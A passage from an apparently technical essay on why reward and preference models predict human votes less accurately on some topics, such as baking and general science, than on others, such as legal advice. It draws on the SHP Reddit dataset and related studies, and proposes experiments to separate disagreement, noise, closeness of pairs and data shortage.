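| Legal advice | 20,000 | 77% | 80% |
| Simple explanations | 20,000 | 74% | 73% |
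| General science | 13,000 | 67% | 69% |

The topics fall in the same order as under the shared model, and the gap between legal advice and general science is still ten points, or about five standard errors. General science had a third fewer pairs, but at three points per doubling of the data, this would explain only about two points of the gap. Legal advice and simple explanations had equal amounts of data, and the three-point gap between them is small enough to be noise. Neither pooled training nor the number of pairs seems to explain most of the difference between law and science, though threads on the two forums may differ in length and quality.

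Pooling data from different communities can still do some harm. *ComPO* (2024) compared preference models trained on Reddit data with and without the name of the community, and including the name raised accuracy overall. SteamSHP's input format has no place for the name, so the model has to infer it from the post. This could reduce accuracy for a small community with unusual tastes. It is less likely to do so for baking, which supplied 13% of the unfiltered Reddit training pairs, twice the share of legal advice.

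### Fewer but clearer pairs

The quality of the pairs can matter more than their number. Stanford NLP trained only on SHP pairs in which the winner had at least twice the loser's score, and reports that this worked better than training on everything. A comment with 21 points may have beaten one with 20 by luck, because two different votes would reverse the label. If the scores were 40 and 20, reversing the label would take more than 20 changed votes. Stanford NLP also used at most five pairs per post to keep the model from overfitting to a few busy threads.

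The same selection was also tested on cooking alone, with a three-billion-parameter model. Training on the filtered data raised accuracy on test pairs with a score ratio below 3.5 and did not lower it on the rest. Pairs with wide margins are easier to predict at test time, but the model also improved on close pairs, even though filtering had removed them from its training data, so the discarded pairs must have contributed mostly noise.

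Strict filtering doesn't always help. It lowered accuracy in Gooding and Mansoor's experiments on summaries, which compared training sets of equal size, whereas the Stanford group's filter improved results even with less data. One possible reason is that many close pairs on Reddit mostly reflect luck and timing, while annotators who disagree about two summaries have read both.

A model can also learn from fewer pairs if it has better information about each one. *ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues, 2025) used MultiPref, the dataset with four raters per pair, to train a model on one rater's choice for each pair. The training also used how strongly the raters agreed, so that the model learned larger score differences for pairs with more agreement. With 70% of the training pairs, this model scored 53.1 on RewardBench 2, while an ordinary Bradley–Terry model trained on all of them scored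 52.6. The method reduces the number of pairs needed but not the labour, since measuring agreement requires several ratings of each pair.

Datasets of equal size differ in how useful they are for training. *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (2026) describes models trained on 10,000 pairs from each of four datasets and tested on UltraFeedback, a set of chatbot answers with labels based on GPT-4's scores. It measures how large a score difference the training pairs produce and how well they connect to the test questions. SHP connected best, but UltraFeedback's own training pairs gave the highest accuracy because they produced much larger score differences. The comparison favours UltraFeedback because its training and test labels come from the same source.

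Two comments can have close scores because few people voted or because thousands voted and split almost evenly. In the first case, the topic does lack good data, and more votes would give a clearer label. In the second, the label is weak because people disagree, so more votes wouldn't fix it. A score ratio doesn't distinguish the two cases. SHP's documentation also doesn't give the share of pairs above a twofold ratio in each community, so it's unclear whether baking has more weak labels than legal advice.

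### Transfer between topics

A shortage of pairs on one topic matters less if a model can learn from pairs on another. The trial by Wang and colleagues at Alibaba suggests that it often can. Their model trained only on StackExchange's mathematics site predicted Arena votes as well as the one trained on the whole network. On RMB, a benchmark of helpful and harmless answers labelled mainly by GPT-4, the mathematics model scored 75.0% and the whole-network model 76.7%. A model trained on an equal number of pairs from Reddit scored only 59.5% on RMB, though Reddit covers far more everyday subjects.

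Much of what makes people prefer an answer evidently applies across subjects. Clear explanations and direct replies probably help on any forum. This weakens the argument that preferences about baking are hard to predict because there are too few baking pairs. It could also explain why SteamSHP does well on veterinary questions with so few examples of them. But these benchmarks average over many subjects, so a model could score well while missing something particular to baking, such as why a cake sinks.

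A preference model trained on one style of writing can be less accurate on another, even when the topic stays the same. Wu and Choudhury had a language model rewrite the training pairs in formal language, then tested the resulting preference models on the original posts. Accuracy fell from 77% to 71% on legal advice, from 74% to 67% on simple explanations and from 67% to 63% on general science, although the questions and the recorded winners were unchanged. Accuracy recovered by two to five percentage points when they also gave the model unlabelled posts in the original style, so that it learned to represent both styles alike.

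Differences in how people label the data may have a similar effect. In *When In-Distribution Gains Fail*, Le, Cao and colleagues (2026) trained large preference models on labels from smaller ones and tested them on other datasets of the same broad kind. One large model trained on NVIDIA's HelpSteer3 was slightly more accurate than its small teacher on held-out HelpSteer3 pairs. On Anthropic's helpfulness data, it was 2.6 points less accurate than the teacher, even with a training method designed to improve transfer. Adding pairs of the wrong kind may therefore do little to improve predictions on a topic.

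### When extra data helps most

Wang and colleagues trained models on a large amount of StackExchange data, then fine-tuned them. The gain from the first stage varied with the size of the fine-tuning dataset. The table lists this gain for the 72-billion-parameter models, in percentage points of accuracy after correcting for style.

| Test set | 7,000 fine-tuning pairs | 100,000 pairs | 800,000 pairs |
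|---|---|---|---|
| Programming (MBPP-Plus) | +8.3 | +4.4 | +0.1 |
| Mathematics (MATH) | +7.2 | +5.4 | +3.7 |
| Knowledge (MMLU-Pro) | +4.8 | +2.7 | +0.3 |
| Planted flaws (OffsetBias) | +6.6 | +0.8 | −0.4 |
| Arena votes | +1.9 | +1.8 | +0.8 |

The extra stage helps most where fine-tuning data is scarce, as the data-shortage view predicts. With 800,000 pairs, it adds almost nothing on three of the five tests.

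The Arena row gives this view less support. Without the StackExchange stage, moving from the 7,000-pair dataset to the 800,000-pair one removes 40% of the errors on programming and 31% on mathematics, but only 10% on Arena votes. The datasets also differ in their questions and labels, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of size. Still, the result is consistent with the earlier finding that more StackExchange data didn't lower the loss on subjective test sets.

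### Reading a learning curve

A learning curve tests whether a topic lacks data more directly than a comparison of community sizes does. Researchers train the same model on, say, 10%, 20%, 40% and 80% of a topic's pairs and measure accuracy each time on the same held-out pairs. If accuracy is still rising at the largest share, the topic is short of data. If it has levelled off, something else limits it, such as disagreement, noisy labels or a model that can't use the information in the text.

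Spangher and colleagues give such curves for several fields. Their model was still improving on creative writing when the data ran out, but on mathematics answers, legal outcomes and press releases it levelled off after 30% to 60% of the data. This supports the data-shortage view for fiction, one of the fields where written criteria capture the least. In a later run on story upvotes, the AUC kept rising by about 0.03 with each doubling of the training data, up to the full 76,867 texts. At that rate, another doubling would raise the full model's AUC from 0.79 to about 0.82.

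Most of the older curves, however, come from tests in which texts from the same group, such as answers to one question, could appear in both the training and test data. A model can then score well by recognising the group. When the researchers kept groups apart in a task on newspaper homepages, the AUC fell from 0.86 to 0.82. They trust the shapes of the older curves but not their heights. The shapes may also be unreliable, because performance on mathematics answers levels off in the older curves, while performance on mathematics bounties, where groups were kept apart, keeps improving with more data. This difference may be real, since the two tasks use different labels, or it may come from the flawed test. On both bounty tasks, the full model's lead over written criteria also grew with more data, but only slightly. After a correction for spurious cues, the lead rose from about zero with an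 eighth of the data to 0.013 on mathematics and 0.006 on programming with all of it.

A curve can also be flat because of how the researchers trained the model. Kaufmann and colleagues trained an ordinary preference model with eight billion parameters on increasing shares of MultiPref and averaged the results over 30 runs.

| Share of training pairs | MultiPref test set, three passes | MultiPref test set, two passes | RewardBench 2, three passes |
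|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 71.0% | 71.8% | 33.2 |
| 50% | 71.2% | 74.2% | 46.2 |
| 100% | 70.9% | 74.2% | 52.6 |

With two passes through the data, accuracy on MultiPref's own test set rises by more than two points as training pairs are added, then levels off. With three passes it doesn't improve, because overtraining hides the benefit of more data. That flat result could be misread as evidence that fewer than 800 pairs had taught the model everything it could learn. On RewardBench 2, where guessing scores 25, the model trained with three passes keeps improving almost to the end as pairs are added. So the same training pairs can be more than enough for predicting one group's choices but too few for recognising correct answers.

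Whether a curve flattens also depends on the method. *CDRRM* (2026) describes a system in which one model writes a scoring rubric and another, the judge, applies it. The judge improved between 1,000 and 3,000 training examples and then stayed level up to 20,000. The rubric writer gained only 0.4 points between 1,000 and 12,000 examples, from 85.6 to 86.0. The researchers think that explicit rubrics leave the judge with less to learn. The remaining errors must have a cause other than a shortage of training data, possibly the rubrics themselves. A model trained directly on preferences might keep improving with the same data.

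Even if accuracy keeps rising with more data, collecting enough can be impractical, since each doubling requires as much new data as all the data before it. If accuracy rose three points per doubling, a model would need about 20 times as many baking pairs, or nearly 900,000, to be as accurate on baking as SteamSHP-Large is on legal advice.

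## Evidence that would separate the explanations

A model that picks the winner in 67% of baking pairs can get the other 33% wrong for three reasons. In some pairs, the label contradicts any sensible prediction because readers were split or luck decided the votes. In others, the label depends on something in the text that this kind of model can't detect. The model could have got the rest right with more or better training data.

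Write $a$ for the model's accuracy, $a_{\mathcal V}$ for the best accuracy its family of models could reach with unlimited good data, and $a^*$ for the accuracy ceiling. Then

$$1-a = (1-a^*) + (a^*-a_{\mathcal V}) + (a_{\mathcal V}-a)$$

If the ceiling for baking were 80% and the family's best were 72%, the labels would account for 20 of the 33 points of error, the model family for 8 and the data for 5. These numbers are invented, because the ceiling for a forum can't be determined from the votes in SHP, the Reddit dataset. The five explanations differ mainly in which of these three shares should be larger on the hard topics.

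| Explanation | Source of the extra error | More votes behind each test label | Larger model | More training pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People disagree | Labels | Accuracy rises | Little change | Little change |
| Answers can't be checked | Labels and model family | Accuracy rises | Helps less than on checkable topics | Helps less than on checkable topics |
| Standards are unstated | Model family | Little change, since people already agree | Helps if the model picks up the standard | Helps, since examples carry the standard |
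| Voters lack expertise | Labels | Removes random mistakes but not shared ones | Little change | Little change |
| Data is scarce or weak | Data | Little change | Little change | Accuracy rises |

An experiment should change one thing at a time. Extra votes on the training pairs, for instance, would also give the model cleaner examples, so accuracy could rise because of either the labels or the data.

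### Hard topics or close pairs

The table doesn't show how close in quality the two answers in each pair are. When two answers are almost equally good, people disagree more, models miss the small differences, and learning those differences takes more data. A topic can therefore look hard to predict just because its dataset contains more close pairs.

Suppose a model is right on 85% of clear pairs and 60% of close ones, whatever the topic. It would score 80% on a forum where four fifths of the pairs are clear, and 67% on one where 28% are. The mix of clear and close pairs would then reproduce the gap between legal advice and baking, even if neither subject were harder to predict in itself.

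The Stanford group that built SHP found strong preferences easier to predict than weak ones. It recommends plotting accuracy against the ratio of the two comments' scores instead of reporting one number, and gives such a plot for cooking, where accuracy rises with the ratio.

Closeness also affects how much data a model needs. *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* describes an experiment that kept the order of the answers to each question but spaced their scores evenly, so that no two were nearly tied. Models then ranked the answers much more accurately, especially when they had few training examples. The gain was largest on pairs whose scores had been closest.

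Speech is the clearest case where closeness changes the results while the subject stays the same. *The Limits of Reference-Free Speech Quality Metrics as Evaluators and Rewards* (Asonitis, Zuluaga Gomez and colleagues, 2026) tested automatic quality scores on six sets of synthetic speech. In each pair, two systems read the same text, and the test was whether the automatic score favored the clip that listeners preferred.

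| | Older clips with audible defects (BVCC) | Clean commercial clips (TTS-HP) |
|---|---|---|
| Two halves of the listener panel choose the same clip | 81% | 53% |
| Accuracy of SCOREQ, an automatic score | 90.9% | 50.2% |
| Accuracy of UTMOSv2, another automatic score | 89.9% | 52.8% |
| Accuracy of always picking the longer clip | 51.7% | 52.4% |

The two datasets also differ in their listeners and in how judgements were collected. But when Asonitis and colleagues kept only the pairs with two clean clips, accuracy moved towards 50% in all six datasets. The automatic scores still rated a clean clip above a copy with added noise at least 98% of the time, and failed only on pairs of different clean recordings.

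The study puts the human ceiling on the commercial clips at 76.4%, the share of listeners who side with the majority on pairs with a clear majority. This is probably too high, because it counts each listener's own vote toward the majority and includes only lopsided pairs. If fifteen people voted by tossing coins and only pairs with at least eleven matching votes counted, the figure would still be 76%. The 53% agreement between half-panels is more informative and, by the same reasoning as for research reports, implies a ceiling between 53% and 62% for predicting one half-panel's choice.

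Something similar could explain part of the gap between topics on Arena. Two chatbots may both answer an everyday question well, while one of them still gets a mathematics problem wrong. If so, votes on everyday questions are hard to predict because both answers are good, and votes on mathematics will become harder to predict as chatbots make fewer mistakes.

Lv and colleagues deliberately gave experts pairs of research reports that were close in quality. For each question, they removed reports with obvious errors or disorganised citations and kept the best two, because a model learns little from easy pairs. Agreement was higher on law than on the arts, but perhaps only because the best two law reports tended to differ more in quality.

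### Matching topics on closeness

To compare topics fairly, researchers can sort each topic's pairs into bins by closeness and measure accuracy within each bin. They then average the bins with the same weights for every topic. With $a_{t,b}$ for the accuracy on topic $t$ in bin $b$, and $w_b$ for the shared weights, the matched accuracy is

$$\tilde a_t = \sum_b w_b\,a_{t,b}$$

If legal advice's 13-point lead over baking fell to two points after pairs were matched on closeness, closeness would explain most of the lead, but if it stayed at 13, closeness could not be the reason. Anyone can run this test with public data, because SHP lists both comments' scores for every pair and the ratio of the scores can serve as the measure of closeness.

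The ratio is an imperfect measure, though. Scores of 4 and 2 have the same ratio as scores of 400 and 200, but the first pair may come from only four votes, while the second requires at least 598. Forums with little traffic will have more pairs with few votes.

Reddit scores also follow people's independent preferences only loosely. In *GuessTheKarma* (2018), players of an online game chose between two images from Reddit. They were more likely to prefer the higher-scoring image when the gap in scores was large, but the link was weak. *Principled Evaluation with Human Labels* (2021) reanalysed the data and found that knowing which image had the higher score was less informative than asking three people, even though most of the images had received hundreds or thousands of votes. SHP's scores may follow preferences more closely, because two comments under one question have more similar audiences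 than two separate image posts.

A vote gap can also mean different things on different websites. Filtering by score ratio improved the Stanford models, but when Wang and colleagues at Alibaba sorted StackExchange pairs by score difference, the size of the difference did not affect how well the trained models predicted preferences.

The most basic problem is that votes don't distinguish answers of similar quality from answers people disagree about. A 55-to-45 split can mean that everyone finds the answers about equally good, or that two groups each strongly prefer a different one. Matching on votes treats these cases alike, so if people's tastes differ more on baking, matching would remove that difference along with any difference in how close the answers are in quality.

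Researchers can let raters call a tie to distinguish differences of taste from cases where raters see little difference between the answers. In *Diffusion Large Language Models as Judges* (2026), six people compared 120 pairs of answers. Without one rater who often disagreed with the rest, 63% of the disagreements were between someone who called a tie and someone who picked a winner. When two raters both picked a winner, they agreed well, with an average kappa of 0.68. A forced choice would have made many of those ties look like differences of taste.

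Raters can also say how much better the winner is. *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) uses NVIDIA's HelpSteer3 data to test whether these ratings predict another rater's choice. When the other raters agreed on a winner but found it only slightly better, the remaining rater agreed 96.4% of the time. When they found it clearly better, averaging 2 or more on the three-point scale, the rate was 100%, but NVIDIA's filter guarantees that result. It had already dropped pairs with ratings more than two points apart, so the remaining rater could not have preferred the other response. Testing how well these ratings measure the closeness of two responses requires unfiltered data.

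### Noise or unread signal

Even among equally close pairs, a model's errors could come from random variation in the votes or from something the model fails to detect. A test–retest study helps distinguish these causes by showing people the same pair again after a delay, with their earlier choice hidden and the order of the answers reversed.

Let $R_b$ be the rate at which two people agree and $R_w$ the rate at which one person makes the same choice twice. If the order of the answers is random and people don't remember their first choice, the variation in votes divides into three shares that add up to one:

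| Share of the variation | Size | Example with $R_b$ = 70% and $R_w$ = 85% |
|---|---|---|
| Preferences that people share | $2R_b-1$ | 40% |
| Stable personal taste | $2(R_w-R_b)$ | 30% |
| Passing influences, such as mood or inattention | $2(1-R_w)$ | 30% |

A model given only the text can learn the preferences that readers share. If it is also given information about the reader, it can learn personal taste, but no model can predict passing influences. Measuring how much each of the three affects choices, separately for law and baking, would show whether readers of baking texts have firm but different tastes or choose less consistently.

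*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) includes a small retest of this kind. Its participants compared two answers to their own past ChatGPT questions, one written with access to personal information about them and one without. Ten people repeated 75 comparisons three days later.

| First choice | Same answer preferred again |
|---|---|
| Slightly better | 17 of 29 (58.6%) |
| Much better | 34 of 46 (73.9%) |
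| All | 51 of 75 (68.0%) |

Taken at face value, 68% consistency means that passing influences account for 64% of the variation. By the reasoning used earlier for agreement between people, even a model with perfect information about each person could predict only 68% to 80% of the choices. The true limit may be higher, because a switch to "about the same" counted as a change. With so few comparisons, the overall rate has a standard error of about five percentage points, and the difference in consistency between slight and strong preferences could be due to chance.

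The study's own preference model was 72.8% accurate on strong preferences, close to the 73.9% rate at which people repeated them. The model may still have had room to improve, because the same calculation shows that the ceiling for those pairs could be as high as 85%.

Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) point out in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* that the widely used preference datasets seldom include such repeats. They found some by accident in PRISM, which has 1,500 participants from around the world. One person rated the same reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100 out of 100 on different occasions. Of 44 exact repeats with ratings at least 15 points apart, they judged that 25 concerned content that gave people no basis for a stable preference, and that 14 could reasonably be judged in more than one way. But they selected these cases because the ratings had changed, so the cases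 can't show how often people change their minds. A person's ratings can also rise or fall together without changing which answer that person prefers.

If people are retested after a short delay, they remember their first choice and look more consistent than they are, but after a long delay their standards may have changed. *Measuring Preferred Representation in AI-generated Images with Community Scorers* (2026) describes one rater who scored the same images again after six months. The scores mostly moved by a single level, apparently because the rater had become more sensitive to errors in how the images represented the community. Such learning lowers measured consistency, even though the later ratings may be better.

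Retests also can't detect when raters consistently interpret a criterion differently. If one rater takes "helpful" to mean informative and another takes it to mean comforting, both may repeat every choice. Their disagreement then counts as personal taste in the formula, but clearer instructions might remove it.

### Larger panels

Having more people judge each pair would show how much of the unexplained variation is shared among them. In *Same Words, Different Judgments* (Broukhim, Weibel and Jolly, 2026), about nine people rated each answer to 100 questions from PRISM. The reliability of one person's rating was 0.24 for written answers and 0.31 for spoken versions. The reliability of the panel's average was 0.74 for written answers and 0.81 for spoken ones.

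Reliable ratings don't guarantee a reliable choice of answer, because part of the reliability can come from differences between questions. Broukhim and colleagues found that the text and audio panels preferred the same answer on only 53 of the 100 questions. Either hearing an answer changes people's preferences, or nine people are too few to settle which answer is better. Comparing two separate text panels would help distinguish these explanations.

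A large panel can also show that noise is not the main problem. *Caption-Mediated Perceived-Safety Estimation for Pedestrian Routing* (2026) describes a model that predicts how safe a street looks to people. Its predictions had a correlation of 0.26 with the average of about seven ratings per image. The highest correlation any model could be expected to reach with such a noisy average is the square root of the average's reliability, here 0.74, so the model missed a lot of what the raters shared. That limit would be 0.87 with twenty ratings per image and only 0.37 with one. The model's correlation with single ratings was about 0.13, so it reached roughly a third of the limit whether it was compared with single ratings or with the average of seven.

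### Prolific's 66%

Prolific's 2026 report, *The State of HUMAINE*, shows the need for a retest most clearly. Prolific recruits research participants and sells access to them, so it has a commercial interest in concluding that human judgement is hard to replace. In the study, 23,707 people in Britain and the United States each talked to two anonymous chatbots about a subject of their choice and then compared them. Prolific's models correctly predicted about 66% of the 50,769 votes that had a clear winner.

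Prolific tried several ways to raise this figure. Having a chatbot read both conversations and predict the winner changed accuracy by about one point, even when the chatbot also saw the rater's earlier explanations. Models that sorted people into hidden groups did not improve accuracy. A chatbot also proposed features that seemed to explain people's choices, but adding them lowered accuracy by 1.4 points when the chatbot scored them without knowing the winner.

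The errors were concentrated in close pairs. The measured gap in quality between the two conversations was more than twice as large when the winner was clear. Prolific expects close pairs to become more common as chatbots improve. The share of contests decided by length or flattery has already risen from 6.6% towards 9%.

Prolific's argument that 66% accuracy is a natural limit relies on comparing two numbers that measure different things. People rated the chatbots overall and on four qualities, and a single underlying factor explained 65% of the variance in the five ratings. Prolific thinks the match with 66% accuracy is "probably not a coincidence". But the 65% measures how closely one person's ratings move together, and it could be the same whether the winner was obvious from the conversation or random. The scales also differ, since guessing gives 50% accuracy while a share of variance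 starts near zero.

Prolific writes that the errors in the remaining 34% could come from real signal that its models can't extract or from people's own inconsistency. It plans to run the test–retest study needed to decide, but has not yet done so. A retest alone would not settle the question, because each person judged their own conversations and nobody else voted on the same pair. Fine-tuning a large preference model on the votes would be the most direct check for signal the models missed, but Prolific does not list it among its attempts.

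### Larger models and more data on one topic

If people agree on a topic's pairs and the model still gets them wrong, the remaining error must come from the model or its training data. To separate these, researchers can train several sizes of model on several amounts of data from that topic alone, and fit a curve to the loss on held-out pairs:

$$L(N,D) = E + \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}}$$

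$N$ is the number of parameters and $D$ is the number of training pairs. The second term shrinks with larger models and the third with more data, so they correspond to the model and data terms in the split of the error. $E$ is the loss that remains however large $N$ and $D$ become.

$E$ can still include signal that every model in the series misses, so it needs to be compared with how much the raters disagree. If people split 70 to 30 on every pair, the unavoidable loss is 0.88 bits per pair. A fitted $E$ of 0.95 bits would then mean that even the largest models of this kind would miss 0.07 bits of signal about the preferences people share.

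There is much less evidence on legal advice and baking. Stanford NLP's larger preference model has about four times as many parameters as its smaller one, but the gap between the two topics is 13 points for both models. This is some evidence that limited model capacity doesn't explain the gap, but both models are small and old, and a thirty-fold increase in parameters could have a different effect.

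It also matters whether a model is trained on one topic or many. The Stanford group warns that a model trained on cooking will do badly on questions about cars, while StackExchange's mathematics pairs were as useful for predicting Arena votes as pairs from the whole network. A learning curve for baking alone shows how much predictions improve with more baking pairs. A second curve, with pairs from other topics added, would show whether baking needs more pairs of its own or whether pairs from other topics would also help.

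### Experts and lay people on the same pairs

Studies comparing experts with lay people have mostly used ratings of single answers, often with different questions for each group. To test whether expertise explains the differences in predictability between topics, a study must have both groups choose between the same two answers, under the same instructions and without seeing any votes.

People with professional training may also be more careful raters in general. A crossed design, in which lawyers and professional bakers both judge legal pairs and baking pairs, would help separate this from expertise. If expertise matters, lawyers should agree with one another more than bakers do on legal pairs, but less than bakers do on baking pairs. If lawyers agree more on both, the reason is something else, such as care or reading habits.

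High agreement among bakers would also suggest that accuracy on baking is low because the forum's voters miss a standard that experts share, and that a model trained on bakers' choices could do better. If bakers disagreed as much as everyone else, using better-informed voters would not improve accuracy.

### What survives in three cases

A shortage of data is the weakest explanation for the 13-point gap between legal advice and baking, since baking is harder to predict despite having twice as many training pairs. Checkability doesn't fit well either, because readers can try a recipe at home but can rarely test legal advice. However, probably few voters try the recipe before voting. The gap could still come from disagreement among voters, their lack of expertise, Reddit's voting procedure, or a difference in how close the paired answers are. Bakers may also share an unstated standard that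 the models miss. Independent votes from several people on the same pairs would help separate these explanations, but SHP contains only total scores. Measuring accuracy by score ratio in each forum would be an easier first step.

**Research reports.** Differences in taste, closeness or expertise could each explain why experts agreed more on law than on the arts. Lv and colleagues rotated their 16 experts across questions, so someone without legal training may have judged a report on law. A language model using a general rubric written by people picked the preferred report 48.8% of the time, no better than guessing. A 30-billion-parameter model reached 58.5% when prompted to write a rubric for each question, and 65.7% after training on experts' preferences. This supports the idea that general written standards miss much of what experts want, but it doesn't explain why topics differ. The final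 accuracy is an average over topics, so it can't show whether the system did worse where experts disagreed more. Reporting accuracy for each topic and collecting more votes per pair would address both problems.

The GPQA pairs, which cover graduate-level science, are labeled from an answer key rather than by voters, so almost all of the 72-billion-parameter preference model's 36% error comes from the model or its training data. Both seem to matter, because more StackExchange data lowered the loss of the largest model but not of the smaller ones. The missing evidence is the accuracy of current reasoning models on the same pairs. If they score above 90%, the pairs were hard only for models that couldn't do the science.

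### A study that could settle most of the dispute

One study could combine these tests on legal advice, physics, philosophy and baking, the two easiest and two hardest to predict of the larger SHP forums, with 1,000 test pairs from each. The posts should be newer than the models' training data, which may include the old threads.

A separate group of raters would first score each answer on its own. The researchers would use these scores to give every topic the same mix of pairs that are close in quality and pairs that clearly differ. They would also include some pairs in which one answer is a copy of the other with a deliberate flaw. Like the added noise in the speech study, these pairs would let the researchers check that the models can detect a known difference.

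Ten people would then compare the answers in each pair without seeing Reddit's scores. They could call a tie, say how much better the winner was, and name the answer they would choose if ties weren't allowed. After several weeks, they would repeat a quarter of the comparisons in reverse order. *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026) used similar repeats for ratings of how alike two answers are, and added pairs of identical answers to check that raters were paying attention.

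This comes to 50,000 votes. Broukhim and colleagues paid $12 an hour, and their participants took 79 seconds on average to judge a pair of written answers. At that pay and speed, the votes would cost about $13,000 before fees. Lawyers and bakers would cost more, but five of each could judge a smaller sample of legal and baking pairs.

Finally, the researchers would train models of about 1, 8 and 70 billion parameters on 2,500 to 20,000 pairs from each forum, doubling the number each time. The legal advice forum has only about 21,000 training pairs, and the researchers would need to collect new ones for physics and philosophy. They would score each model on the test pairs twice, once using Reddit's winner as the label and once using the panel's.

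| Result | Explanation it would support |
|---|---|
| The gap between topics disappears after matching | Some forums have closer pairs |
| People disagree more on baking but repeat their own choices | Tastes differ more on baking |
| People often change their own choices on baking | Preferences there are weak or careless |
| Bakers agree on baking pairs much more than lawyers do | Forum voters lack expertise |
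| Models predict the panel's winner much better than Reddit's | Reddit's voting procedure distorts the labels |
| People agree, and accuracy on baking rises with more pairs | Baking lacks training data |
| People agree, and accuracy on baking rises with model size | Small models can't read the signal |

Several of these explanations could be true at once, and the sizes of the effects would show how much each contributes. With 1,000 pairs per topic, the difference in accuracy between two topics has a standard error of about two percentage points, so the study could detect a remaining gap of five or six points but not a gap of two points.

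The hardest result to interpret would be one where raters agree about baking but prediction accuracy stays flat as models and datasets grow. The raters might share an unwritten standard, or they might be using knowledge of baking that the models lack. The researchers could ask raters to explain their choices on those pairs, then give the explanations to a chatbot as a rubric for judging new pairs. If the chatbot's choices matched the raters', the standard could be written down.
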